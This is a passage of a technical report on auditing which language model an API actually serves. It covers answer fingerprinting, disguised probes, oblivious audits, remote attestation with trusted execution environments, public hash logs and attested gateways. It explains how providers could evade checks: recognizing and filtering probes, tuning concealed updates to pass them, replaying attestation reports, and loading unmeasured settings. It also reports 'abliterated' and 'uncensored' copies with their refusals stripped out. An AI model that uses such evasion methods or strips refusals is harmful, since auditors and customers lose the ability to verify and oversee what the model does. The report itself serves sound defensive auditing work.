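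Even two official endpoints for the same model can differ. *One Token Is Enough* measured how much endpoints differed in their one-word answers to simple requests, such as naming a random number. Two samples from the same model typically differed by 0.14 and samples from different models by 0.46. GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 at OpenAI differed by 0.39. Both companies are authorized to serve the model, and the cause could be harmless, such as different precision or a different update. But an auditor checking a third seller of GPT-4 would reach different verdicts depending on which of the two was the reference.

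An auditor without an official reference can sometimes learn about a closed model by comparing its answers with those of other models. In the same study, Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was 0.14 away from an open-weight Qwen model, as close as two samples of one model usually are. The two gave nearly the same one-word answers, but the result doesn't show why, or whether Writer trained the model further. The method also works only if the comparison set includes the right model, so it can't reveal a switch to a cheaper unpublished version.

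If the developer is the only seller, the auditor can only compare the endpoint with its own past behavior. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a threat they call a concealed update, in which the developer changes the system and tunes the new version to answer the expected probes as the old one did. The developer may not regard this as substitution, because it still considers the system the same model. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that full API access and unlimited queries would not help the auditor. The developer's published benchmark scores don't help much either, since benchmark questions are among the easiest prompts to recognize.

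### Probes that look like ordinary requests

If the provider can recognize probes, an auditor can try to disguise them. This is difficult because many of the most informative prompts are unusual, such as repeated requests for 16 random bits, which few customers make.

*One Token Is Enough* divides providers that substitute models into those that don't inspect traffic, those that filter out known probes and those that imitate the declared model. It says its method should also work against filtering because an auditor can reword "name a random color" in endless ways, but it left testing this to future work. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* ran a similar experiment on its own probes. A simple text classifier flagged all 13 plainly worded requests for random output and three of four disguised ones. With eight answers per model, the researchers could still almost always identify which of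 six models had answered the disguised requests, if they had reference answers to the same wording. When they had references only for the plain wording, accuracy fell to between 50% and 75%, so each new disguise needs its own reference answers. The researchers call a provider that recognizes the meaning of a request, whatever its wording, "the key open threat".

Ristea and Mavroudis propose splitting the probes into a public set, which anyone can use to repeat the audit, and a private set, which the auditor rotates. If an endpoint's answers to the public probes stay the same while its answers to the private ones change, the provider has probably adapted to the public set. An experiment in *AgentProv* supports the idea. A small Qwen model trained to imitate a larger one's tool choices on 48 probe templates passed the test on those templates but failed on 12 it had not seen. Private probes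 also have to look like ordinary traffic, coming from varied accounts and places, because a provider can recognize an auditor's account as easily as an auditor's prompt.

The hardest probe for a provider to recognize is a real customer's request. If customers keep their prompts and answers, an auditor can pick some to check months later. The provider can't filter for those requests because nobody had chosen them when it answered them. The rank test and *API-TAIL* need only one answer per prompt, so they could work on these records if the auditor has a reference copy of the model and knows the sampling settings. Signed receipts would show that the customers had not altered the answers. However, a provider could still favor customers it suspects of sharing their records, and this approach doesn't work for closed-weight models.

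### Hiding the auditor's questions

An auditor can also let the provider know about an audit but hide which answers count. Godinot and colleagues designed such an "oblivious audit" to check whether a classifier favors one group of people over another. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate questions. The provider answers all of them and sends the auditor a digest, a short value that commits it to those answers. The auditor then retrieves a random subset of the answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading entries from a database without its owner learning which ones. The provider therefore can't tailor its answers to the subset.

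The auditor also plants checks, which are questions whose genuine answers it already has, for example from using the provider's public API as an ordinary customer. If the provider falsifies $m$ of $N$ answers, and each of $k$ planted checks goes unnoticed with probability $u$, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

$$1-\left(1-u\,\frac{m}{N}\right)^{k}.$$

This is the earlier formula with the share of falsified answers replacing the substituted share. If the provider recognizes every check, $u$ is 0 and so is the chance of catching it.

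Hiding the questions helps by forcing the provider to falsify more answers. In one calculation, a provider wanted to hide half of a racial gap in predictions about which defendants would reoffend. When the provider knew the 1,389 questions, it had to change 39 answers, and 50 planted checks would have caught it 68% of the time. When the auditor hid the same number of questions among 2,778, the provider had to change 156 answers, and the chance of catching it rose to 90%. On a hate-speech dataset where one group was small and the gap was slight, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

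Godinot and colleagues tested fairness, and their method would work poorly for verifying model identity. A provider with a biased classifier has to falsify answers because it has no fair classifier to run instead. A provider that substitutes a cheaper language model usually has the declared model, or can buy access to it. It could answer all 2,778 questions with the declared model, pass without falsifying any answers, and then return to the substitute. Only the planted checks would reveal this, by showing that the audit answers differ from those ordinary customers get. The auditor would have to compare the two sets statistically, because a language model's answers vary, and the check would again work only if the provider did not notice the requests the auditor sent as an ordinary customer.

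An oblivious audit is therefore most useful against a provider that a regulator can force to take part and that would otherwise adjust its answers to a known list of questions. An uncooperative reseller can decline to take part. Godinot and colleagues mention a stronger version, in which the provider computes on encrypted questions and so can't recognize probes by their content, but they think it takes too much computation to be practical at present.

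### The cost of being caught

A provider that filters probes can't be sure that it has found them all. Suppose it recognizes 99% of them and serves a substitute model for all remaining requests, and that one response is enough to identify the substitute. Sixty probes then catch it with probability $1-0.99^{60}$, or 45%. If the penalty for being caught is more than about 2.2 times what the provider saves by cheating, it loses money on average. Substituting fewer requests doesn't help, because the savings shrink at least as fast as the risk. But if the provider recognizes every probe, these tests can't catch it, so no penalty would make cheating unprofitable.

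This reply works best against an established host with large customers and contracts to lose. It is much weaker against the shadow APIs, whose mostly anonymous operators can reopen under another name. A failed test also doesn't prove substitution. A customer may leave a host on a strong suspicion, but a court would probably want more evidence.

### Honest mistakes and careless cheats

A faulty router treats probes like any other request, so $u$ is 1 and the sampling arithmetic applies in full. When Anthropic began misrouting 0.8% of its Sonnet 4 requests in August 2025, 60 probes in separate conversations would have had a 38% chance of including at least one misrouted request. During the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, they would almost certainly have included several. It would have been harder to notice that the misrouted answers were worse, as Anthropic found with its own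 evaluations.

Ristea and Mavroudis recommend outside testing for researchers who want to know whether a system has drifted, and attestation for regulators facing a provider with a reason to hide changes. Tests on answers are good at finding differences that nobody has tried to hide. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* compared hosts of the same open-weight models on OpenRouter and could tell them apart in 14 of 15 pairs. One host openly listed a 4-bit version of a DeepSeek model, and its answers were easy to tell from those of a host that listed 8 bits. The test couldn't separate the remaining pair, two hosts that both listed 16-bit versions of Llama 3.3 70B.

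The tests have also caught resellers that appear to have made little effort to hide, such as the relay where nearly half of the answers sold as Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with the reference. These cases can't show how common successful evasion is, because the same audits would have passed a reseller that recognized the probes and answered them with the genuine model.

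## How does remote attestation tie an answer to particular weights?

Remote attestation makes it much harder for a host to pass a test of its answers by recognizing the test, or to sign a receipt that names the wrong model. A chip in the server measures the software the machine loads and signs the result with a key the host doesn't have. Any customer can check this evidence for their own answers, so recognizing an auditor no longer helps the host.

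The method works only if the host can't tamper with the software after the chip has measured it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) provides that protection. For language models, the TEE is usually a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a physical one. On an ordinary server, the program that runs the virtual machines, the hypervisor, can read and change everything inside them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's design, which assumes the hypervisor is hostile. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never sees, and it detects attempts to alter that memory or put old contents back.

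Chip makers built TEEs to protect a customer's software from the company that owns the server. With a model API, the host owns the server and also chooses the software inside the TEE. The TEE keeps the host from altering that software while it runs, but the host could have installed software designed to deceive the auditor. The auditor therefore has to find out exactly which software is running and what it does.

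### One answer from Llama 3.3 70B

Suppose a host sells Llama 3.3 70B at 16-bit precision and runs it on an NVIDIA B200, a GPU with enough memory for the model's 140 gigabytes of weights. A customer wants evidence that the host isn't serving a 4-bit copy.

When the host starts the virtual machine, the processor hashes the firmware and software image to produce a measurement. Software can add hashes of components that load later to registers that it can extend but not overwrite, using the same kind of hash chain that AEX uses for streamed answers. This prevents the host from passing off an altered server program as the original. The measurement also has to cover the program's launch options, because an unmodified copy of vLLM returns whatever model name the operator sets in them.

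Next, the server program reads the weights from disk, hashes them and adds the hash to the evidence, either in one of the registers or in a free field in the chip's report. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes this arrangement for an open-source server with proprietary weights. Hashing this model at 2 gigabytes per second would take 70 seconds, and the server needs to do it only once, at startup, as in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026). An auditor can download Meta's release and compute the expected hash. An 8-bit or 4-bit copy has a different hash, so this check catches swaps that tests on answers often miss. Saving the same weights in another layout also changes the hash, so a host that does this has to publish the converted file or a way to reproduce it.

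The model runs on the GPU, outside the CPU's protected memory, so the GPU produces a signed report of its own. The report covers the GPU's firmware and whether the GPU is in confidential-computing mode, in which it encrypts its traffic to and from the CPU. The virtual machine should check this report before using the GPU. Otherwise the host could attach a device it controls and change the weights after the server had hashed them.

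The server program then creates a key pair inside the TEE. The private key stays in encrypted memory that the host can't read, so the host can't use the key to sign answers from a different machine.

The customer still has to know that the public key came from this TEE. The customer's software sends a fresh nonce, and the server hashes everything together:

$$d = H(pk \,\|\, n \,\|\, h_W \,\|\, g),$$

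where $pk$ is the public key, $n$ the nonce, $h_W$ the hash of the weights and $g$ the GPU's report. Systems differ in what they combine and where, but in this version the server puts $d$ into the free field of the chip's report. Including the public key prevents the host from keeping one honest machine for inspection and giving customers the key of another. Including the nonce prevents it from replaying a report that it saved before swapping the model.

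The chip now signs the report, which contains the measurements and $d$. AMD's processors sign with a key derived from fuses that AMD sets during manufacturing. Intel's sign in two steps, which *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes. The CPU adds a code to the report that only it can compute, and then the quoting enclave, a small separate TEE, checks the code and signs the report. The host carries the report from the CPU to the enclave but can't change it unnoticed. The signature shows that the report didn't come from a program imitating a TEE on an ordinary server.

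The customer's software, or a service acting for it, verifies the report with four checks:

- It follows the certificates from the signature back to AMD or Intel, and to NVIDIA for the GPU, which exposes reports from fake hardware.
- It checks the firmware version, because researchers have exploited flaws in old firmware to forge reports from early AMD chips.
- It compares the measurements and the hash of the weights with the expected hashes, which exposes changed software and substituted weights.
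- It confirms that the report contains the nonce it sent, which exposes replays.

Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two ways of organizing these checks. Cohere, a Canadian model developer, sells a service called Model Vault Encrypted that runs models in TEEs. On AMD machines, a program on the customer's side sends the nonce and evaluates the evidence itself, using NVIDIA's attestation service for the GPU. On Intel machines, an Intel service evaluates the evidence and issues a signed token that expires after a few minutes. In that case, the customer's program relies on Intel's nonce instead of its own.

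Finally, the server sends the answer back, encrypted or signed under the attested key. Both methods show the customer that the answer came from inside the TEE, but only a signature would convince a third party such as an auditor. With ordinary encryption, the customer and the TEE share a secret, so either of them could have produced a given message.

*Trusted Model Environment* signs each answer together with what produced it:

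$$\sigma_{\inf} = \mathrm{Sign}\big(H(\pi,\ \sigma_{\text{in}},\ \sigma_M,\ \text{output}),\ n\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the system prompt, $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ the signed input and $\sigma_M$ the signed hash of the weights. A host that used the 4-bit copy for one request in twenty could not produce this signature for that request with the 16-bit hash in it, provided the server program is honest. The formula also includes the system prompt, which a hash of the weights leaves out.

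Asking the chip for a new report for every answer would be slow. A server can avoid this by having the chip attest the key once and then signing answers with the key in software. It can also cover a whole batch with one report by hashing the results in pairs, then hashing the pairs, until one value remains. For four results with hashes $L_A$ to $L_D$, the chip signs only

$$\text{root} = H\big(H(L_A, L_B),\ H(L_C, L_D)\big).$$

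The holder of result A needs two more hashes, $L_B$ and $H(L_C, L_D)$, to confirm that the root covers A. For a batch of 1,024 results, ten hashes are enough.

### Why the server's code has to be open

The chip measures the server program, and the server program measures the weights. The chip does not distinguish the language model from the other files it handles. A dishonest host could write a server that hashes Meta's 16-bit file, reports that hash and then loads the 4-bit file. The chip would measure this program correctly and sign a genuine report. To rule this out, an auditor has to read the program's source code and confirm that it loads the same file it hashes.

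An auditor who reads the source code also needs to connect it to the measurement. Compiling the same source twice can produce slightly different files, because compilers and packaging tools may insert dates or order files differently. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone can compile the published source, hash the result and see whether it matches the measurement in the report. Cohere says its code is open source and reproducible. It publishes the expected measurements as signed releases, and each signature goes into a public log. A customer who suspects a special version of the software can look for it in the log.

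An outside auditor can't download a closed model's weights to compute their hash, so the attested hash is only an opaque number. In the scheme that Cai and colleagues outline, a private model's name works as an alias for such a hash. The auditor can still compare hashes over time to detect a change in weights that the model's name doesn't reveal. For example, attested hashes from each round of Facchini's audit would have shown whether OpenAI had replaced the weights behind the GPT-4.1 snapshot whose investment decisions shifted.

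A developer can also use attestation to control who runs its weights. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that rents out machines belonging to anonymous owners. The network encrypts each virtual machine's disk and computes the machine's expected measurements in advance. A key service releases the disk key only after an Intel service has verified the machine's report and the measurements match. If the owner has changed the firmware or the operating system kernel, the disk stays locked. The machines attest again about every 72 minutes, each time with a new nonce. A developer could encrypt its weights in the same way, so that a host could load them only into software the developer had approved.

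### The hardware

Four products come up most often:

| Product | What it isolates | Who vouches for the signing key |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | a virtual machine | Intel |
| AMD SEV-SNP | a virtual machine | AMD |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | a small virtual machine split off from a rented Amazon server | Amazon |
| NVIDIA Confidential Computing | a GPU | NVIDIA |

Attesting a large language model requires confidential computing on both the CPU and the GPU. NVIDIA offers a confidential mode on its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and its newer Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200. Nitro Enclaves cover only the CPU, so they could protect a gateway or a signing service but are a poor fit for a model with 70 billion weights.

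The GPU generation affects how far the encryption reaches. A Hopper H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Llama 3.3 70B at 16 bits needs at least two, which constantly exchange partial results. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) explains that Hopper GPUs leave the link between them unencrypted, while Blackwell GPUs encrypt it. On Hopper, protecting those results therefore depends partly on nobody having physical access to the link.

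AMD's design also shows that these products leave much to the software. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior", meaning that the processor will accurately measure a program with a backdoor and sign the result. The hypervisor can also stop the virtual machine at any time, so a host can avoid producing evidence by switching the service off, but the customer would notice.

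### Attesting where a model came from

DeepInfra's 8-bit Turbo version of Llama 3.3 70B has a different hash from Meta's release, so comparing the two hashes can't show a customer whether DeepInfra made it from Meta's weights. Property attestation can establish facts like this about a model. The TEE performs an operation, such as converting weights to 8 bits, and hashes the input and output. The chip then signs a report covering both hashes and the operation. If the input hash matches Meta's published hash, an auditor can accept the output hash as that of a genuine 8-bit Llama.

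Chantasantitam and colleagues built PAL\*M to provide remote attestation for large generative models, using Intel TDX and an H100 GPU. It covers training data preparation, pretraining, fine-tuning, quantization, evaluation and chat sessions. An earlier system, Laminator, kept the whole computation inside one CPU enclave, which is impractical for large language models because they need GPUs and their training sets don't fit in protected memory.

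The training data was the harder part. The host controls the disk, so it could change a record between one reading and the next. Training programs also read records from disk in random order, and hashing them in sequence would give a different result for every order. PAL\*M uses a multiset hash, which combines the records' hashes in a way that doesn't depend on their order. The server updates it as each record arrives, and the final value can be compared with one for the full dataset.

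One party can request an operation in PAL\*M and another can check it. A customer could ask for a chat session with a fresh challenge, receive the signed evidence and pass it to an auditor or regulator later. PAL\*M added less than 11% to the running time of common operations, compared with the same confidential environment without it. An analysis in Tamarin, a tool for checking security protocols, confirmed the protocol's intended guarantees, assuming that Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware works as described and that nobody attacks it physically.

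### What it costs to run

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. The slowdown comes from communication, because the CPU and GPU encrypt everything they exchange and pass it through a staging area in memory. Its size depends on the hardware, the load and, most of all, the serving software.

Cai and colleagues measured the performance overhead on an H100 in the April 2025 version of their paper. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) used the same type of GPU, rented from Google Cloud. Verma and Drean tested B300 GPUs for Tinfoil, a company that hosts models in TEEs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested B200 GPUs for the vendor Confidential.ai. In the table, throughput is the number of tokens a server produces per second.

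| Measured by | Setup | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | H100, 1 request at a time | throughput down 15.4%, first token 9.2% later |
| Cai and colleagues | H100, 64 requests at once | throughput down 2.9%, first token 16.2% later |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, Mistral 7B | throughput down 15.0%, first token 21.8% later |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | throughput down 17.5%, first token 27.8% later |
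| Asad and Grunseid | four B200s, 229-billion-weight model, tuned software | throughput down about 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | one B200, untuned software | 35 to 39% penalty |
| Verma and Drean | B300, software adapted to confidential mode | about 1% longer between tokens |
| Verma and Drean | vLLM, heavy load | about 30% longer between tokens |
| Verma and Drean | vLLM, light load | over 100% longer between tokens |

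Wang and colleagues give the throughput gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the lower, confidential figure. Calculated this way, the percentages show how many more GPUs a host would need to serve the same traffic. The researchers suggest reserving 15 to 25% extra capacity as a starting point. The larger model also reached its limit earlier in confidential mode. With 32 requests in progress, the typical wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds in ordinary mode, because the confidential server was already full and requests were queuing.

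Asad and Grunseid traced most of the avoidable slowdown in confidential mode to the commands that the CPU sends to the GPU. Each command took about 12 microseconds longer. Their simulated model needed about 181 commands to produce each token for a batch of eight requests. When the CPU sent them one by one, a step took 6,358 microseconds in confidential mode and 2,644 without it. When the GPU recorded the whole sequence and replayed it on a single command, a step took 2,589 microseconds in confidential mode and 2,500 without it, a difference of less than 4%.

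Verma and Drean found another cause in how the software collects each new token. The CPU normally copies the token from the GPU in the background while it prepares the next step. In confidential mode, the copy can block the whole program, leaving the GPU idle. NVIDIA's own serving software and adapted versions of SGLang, another open-source server, move the copy to a separate worker. The vLLM versions in these tests did not, which explains much of the gap between 1% and 30%.

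Companies that sell confidential computing benefit from reporting low overhead, although Tinfoil published the highest figures in the table. Other measurements also show that the slowdown shrinks as the GPU gets more work. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, reports less than 1% extra delay for a 32-billion-weight model with inputs of about 8,000 tokens. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports a similar trend on the H200, an H100 with more memory. For a busy host of Llama 3.3 70B, a slowdown of a few percent is realistic if its engineers tune the software.

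These benchmarks measure the overhead of confidential mode, and proving which model answered adds a little more. Asad and Grunseid did not include attestation or startup in their measurements. Hashing the weights delays each start, but signing an answer takes very little time compared with generating it.

### Who offers it

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of four large providers as of May 22, 2026. Neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offered inference in a TEE at the API layer, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documented any. Customers of those APIs could not request the kind of report described above. Ansari rates the method "near-term", meaning that the technology exists and providers would need roughly two to three years to build it into their products.

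Microsoft, which Ansari's review left out, offered confidential inference on Azure as a preview, according to the June 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. *OTRO* (2026) lists Meta, Microsoft and Google as companies assembling production systems. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) announced a paper, written with the security firm Pattern Labs, that describes a design for running inference this way rather than a service offered to customers.

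Cloud companies more often rent out the hardware. Google Cloud sells confidential virtual machines with Blackwell GPUs, in which a customer can run an open-weight model. The customer loads the weights, so they don't have to ask which model the host is serving. This arrangement doesn't help someone buying answers from a closed-weight model by the token.

Apple and Google have also built clouds for AI features, designed mainly to keep users' data private. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests from Apple devices, and Apple publishes the server software so that researchers can inspect it. *OpenPcc* (2026) reports that outsiders have trouble verifying the assurances of Google's counterpart, Private AI Compute. Neither service was built as a general API where a customer picks a model by name.

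Cohere includes an attestation certificate with every response, which customers' software can check automatically. This goes further than the four providers in Ansari's review, which didn't cover Cohere and classifies hardware-backed certificates for individual outputs as still needing research. Cohere's service runs on dedicated machines, and its list of measured components includes the firmware, the kernel, the inference software and the GPU driver. The weights aren't on the list, although the inference software could hash them.

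Among smaller companies, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* lists NEAR AI Cloud, RedPill, Venice, Tinfoil and Chutes as offering confidential inference in production. An attestation label on such a service may not cover the model's weights. For example, Phala's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), a reseller's product page, lists Anthropic's model with "Intel TDX" as its attestation. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, and its documentation described no confidential service a week before the page's listed creation date. The TEE therefore probably contains Phala's own gateway, which forwards requests to Claude. An attestation report would then support claims about how the gateway handles requests, but not about which weights produced the answer.

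### Why so few APIs offer it

Ansari attributes the gap at the large providers to product decisions rather than missing technology. One reason is that companies market TEEs to buyers who worry about data privacy, and a host can satisfy those buyers without publishing a hash of the weights. A bank that wants nobody to read its prompts may not care whether the model is a 16-bit or an 8-bit copy.

Attesting to a model's identity also requires more openness than attesting to privacy alone. The host has to let outsiders read and rebuild its serving software, and large developers compete partly on how efficiently that software runs. Every update to the software changes the expected hash. If even a fraction of the 223 fingerprints that Ristea and Mavroudis collected for `gpt-4.1` reflected changes to measured software, an attested service would have had to keep publishing and explaining new expected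 hashes.

Engineers also lose some of their usual tools, because NVIDIA disables detailed timing and profiling of the GPU in confidential mode, where they could leak protected data. Faults like those that took Anthropic weeks to trace in 2025 would be harder to investigate on machines its own staff can't inspect.

Anthropic, for example, runs its models on processors from Google and Amazon as well as NVIDIA. Its paper with Pattern Labs considers both accelerators that have their own TEE and a design that extends the CPU's protected area to the accelerator. With either design, a provider that uses several kinds of chip has to build and explain the evidence for each.

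Price has slowed adoption too. Patidar and colleagues, who work at Intel and at a company selling a cheaper alternative, say that the major clouds charge a premium for TEEs and offer few of them. A host that substitutes models has no reason to offer attestation, but as long as most honest hosts don't offer it either, a customer can't infer much from a refusal.

Developers have their own reason to build private clouds, which is to prevent theft of their weights. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a private cloud can keep weights encrypted except inside the protected servers, so a thief would have to break the same protections that guard users' conversations. The post puts the probability that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such clouds by mid-2027 at about 70%. If they do, the hardware for checking a closed-weight model would be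 in place, but customers could use it to check the model only if the developers also published hashes of the weights and let outsiders inspect the software that computes them.

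## What does a valid attestation leave unproved?

A valid attestation report doesn't prove that an answer came from the declared model, even if the developer publishes a hash of its weights and the chips work exactly as their makers describe. Under those conditions, the report shows that a genuine TEE loaded a file with hash $H$, ran software with a known measurement and produced the answer. Someone still has to vouch that $H$ belongs to the declared model, and the report doesn't cover flaws in the measured software or anything that happened outside it.

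### Who vouches for the hash

Anyone can hash the public files of an open-weight model, so the auditor only has to be sure that the files came from the developer. Ristea and Mavroudis describe the equivalent problem in software registries, where attackers upload malicious packages under names that resemble popular ones. Programmers protect themselves with lockfiles, which record the exact version of each package a project uses, and with hashes that later downloads must match.

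An altered copy of a model can be hard to notice without a hash. In November 2026, an intruder replaced a deployment behind an endpoint at Prime Intellect, a company that hosts models. According to the company's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026), the replacement answered requests for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for just over two days with an "abliterated" copy, modified to stop it refusing requests. The copy did as well as the original on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond and on τ-bench, a test of software agents. But on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful prompts, the original refused 98 and the copy refused one.

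The notice doesn't mention attestation. But the altered weights must have a different hash from DeepSeek's release, so a customer who compared an attested hash with the release's hash would have caught the swap. The intruder left the tokenizer, the chat template (which formats messages for the model) and the serving configuration unchanged. Evidence that covered those parts but not the weights could therefore still have matched after the swap.

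Some hosts openly sell altered copies of models. Phala's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026), a product page, also lists an "uncensored" version of Google's Gemma 4 that runs in a TEE. This version refused 11 of 100 prompts, down from all 100, and a third party converted it to 8 bits. A chip will sign a report for this file just as it does for Google's original. Google never published a hash for the altered file, so the customer has to get the expected hash from whoever converted it.

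For a closed-weight model, only the developer and its hosts can compute the hash. What a match proves then depends on who runs the servers:

| Model and server operator | Source of the expected hash | What a match rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, any host | the developer's public files | the host loaded other weights |
| Closed-weight model, outside cloud host | the developer | the host loaded weights the developer did not approve |
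| Closed-weight model, the developer itself | the developer | the developer loaded a file other than the one it hashed |

In the last case, the audited party supplies the reference value for its own audit. If the developer had hashed a 4-bit copy on release day and published the hash under the full-precision name, every later check of that copy would succeed. A hash doesn't reveal how many weights a file contains or how precisely it stores them.

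It is also unclear what would make a closed-weight developer's hash wrong. Anyone can inspect the files released as "Llama 3.3 70B", but OpenAI decides which files count as "GPT-6 Astra". An auditor could show that OpenAI's hash was false only if OpenAI had made some other claim about the file, such as that its weights are in 16-bit format or that it produced the scores in the system card. Auditors of closed-weight models should therefore ask the developer to attach claims like these to the hash.

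### What a public log adds

A developer can make its hashes harder to change by publishing them in a log to which it can add entries but from which it can't remove any. Suppose each entry pairs a model name $N$ with a hash, and customers' software accepts an attested answer only if its hash appears in the log under that name. Then, for all the customers who check,

$$\text{number of weight files served under } N \;\le\; \text{number of log entries for } N.$$

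If the log has only one entry, everyone who checks gets the same weights at any time, so the provider can't serve the genuine model to the auditor and a cheaper one to everyone else. If such a log had covered GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI would have had to add an entry for the update that made the model flatter users, and customers could have checked whether the hash after the rollback matched the earlier one.

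The log works only if everyone sees the same version. An operator could show one version to auditors and another to a particular customer, so independent parties have to compare their copies. They need to exchange only a single hash computed over all the entries.

A log can show that an entry hasn't changed since it was recorded, but not that it was true to begin with. It can also contain several legitimate hashes for one model. A developer that runs its models on chips from different makers, as Anthropic does, may store the same weights in a different layout for each type of chip, and each layout has its own hash. A customer who finds three hashes under one name can't tell whether the third is another layout or a 4-bit copy. Property attestation of the conversion that produced each copy could settle this.

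A trusted inspector could supply what the log lacks by visiting the developer, hashing the weights, checking their number and format, and running the model on some test prompts. The inspector would then sign a statement linking the results to the hash. This would be needed only once per file, because attestation can show that the servers keep loading the same file. Customers would have to trust the inspector's competence and independence, but they would no longer depend only on the company they were auditing. Developers who fear theft could have the inspector work on machines that never leave their premises.

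### What lies outside the measurement

The weights are only one of the things that determine an answer. If $x$ is the customer's message, the answer is roughly

$$y = f_{\text{out}}\big(M_w(\pi \,\|\, f_{\text{in}}(x);\ \theta)\big),$$

where $M_w$ is the model with weights $w$, $\pi$ is the hidden system prompt, $f_{\text{in}}$ and $f_{\text{out}}$ are the filters before and after the model, and $\theta$ stands for settings such as temperature and the amount of reasoning allowed. A hash of the weights fixes $w$ and nothing else. In addition, a router may choose $w$ separately for each request.

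An attested hash of a model's weights file does not prove that the provider has left the model's behavior unchanged. Anthropic built a hidden safeguard into Claude Fable 5 to weaken answers about AI development, and two of the methods it listed, prompt modification and steering vectors, leave the weights file unchanged. Fine-tuning can too, because serving software can keep the added weights in a separate file and apply them while the model runs. The attested hash of the main file would have been the same for flagged requests as for all others. The visible fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 is easier to verify, since the server could sign each answer with the hash of the model that produced it.

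A change to the served configuration produces a different attestation report only if it affects a part the provider has chosen to measure. Ristea and Mavroudis write that any change does, but their definition of a configuration includes retrieval systems, misuse classifiers and routing, which often run on other machines. They also assume that the provider sets up the TEE correctly and operates it honestly. An auditor who suspects the provider can't assume this, and has to read the measured code to see what outside inputs it accepts.

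Meta uses TEEs to run AI features for WhatsApp without being able to read users' messages, and it hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit the system. The audit found 28 issues, 8 of them serious, according to zabuqasem's summary. In one, the server loaded some settings after the measurement, and those settings could inject code into a program that had already passed, changing its behavior without changing the attestation report.

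The audit also found that reports lacked a fresh nonce. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that an attacker who broke into one session could therefore have replayed its report from a fake server indefinitely. Meta fixed this by putting a random number from each connection into the report.

A provider could measure its hidden prompt and filter rules along with the software, but then every small edit would change the expected hash. A more practical design is to measure the program once and have it sign a hash of the current prompt and settings with each answer. Customers could then see when the prompt changed without reading it. Wang and Tian point out that anyone who can guess the hidden text can confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the result. A long system prompt is hard to guess, and mixing a secret random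 value into the hash would prevent the attack.

### An attested gateway in front of an unattested host

Many requests pass through one or more gateways before they reach a host. Customers usually configure only the first gateway and can't see the rest of the path, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026). Attesting a gateway is attractive because the gateway needs no GPU and fits in an ordinary TEE. Wang and Tian's gateway is a good test of what this achieves because its design is unusually strict.

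The customer's software keeps its own list of acceptable measurements for the gateway. The operator publishes a signed registry of the versions it runs, but it can't add anything to the customer's list. After checking the gateway's report, the software sends a contract listing the routes the customer accepts. Each route has four parts,

$$r = (p, m, \alpha, e),$$

where $p$ is the host, $m$ the model name to request from it, $\alpha$ the account to use and $e$ the host's internet address. The contract also states which routes may come first, which failures justify a fallback and how many attempts the gateway may make. The operator signs a policy of its own in the same form, and the gateway follows only the routes and fallbacks that both allow. Routes and prices can therefore change without a new version of the gateway's software.

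Suppose the customer wants Llama 3.3 70B from host A, and from host B only after a temporary failure at A, such as a timeout. The customer's software would judge five possible histories as follows:

| What happened | Accepted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A answered | yes | A is the agreed first choice |
| A timed out, then B answered | yes | a timeout permits B |
| B answered, and the gateway never tried A | no | B may not come first |
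| A failed permanently, then B answered | no | only a temporary failure permits B |
| A timed out, then B answered from another address | no | the address is not the agreed one |

Suppose host A stores the model at 4 bits and sells it as 16-bit. The gateway connects to A's address, and A's certificate confirms that the gateway has reached the right company. The gateway requests "Llama 3.3 70B", passes the answer to the customer unaltered and signs a record of the exchange. This is the history in the table's first row, so the customer's software accepts the record, and everything in it is true.

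Wang and Tian prove that, if the cryptography and the TEE hold, the gateway calls a host only in ways that both the customer and the operator have authorized. They add that the theorem does not establish which model the host runs, because they treat the host as outside the gateway's trust boundary. Their prototype, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, completed 30 live requests, each with a single permitted route. They tested fallbacks only in a controlled setup.

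The gateway's evidence still helps an auditor who tests the answers. If the tests show a different model, the auditor can rule out the gateway, because its record shows which host it called and that it did not rewrite the reply. Without the record, the customer could not tell whether the gateway or the host had swapped the model.

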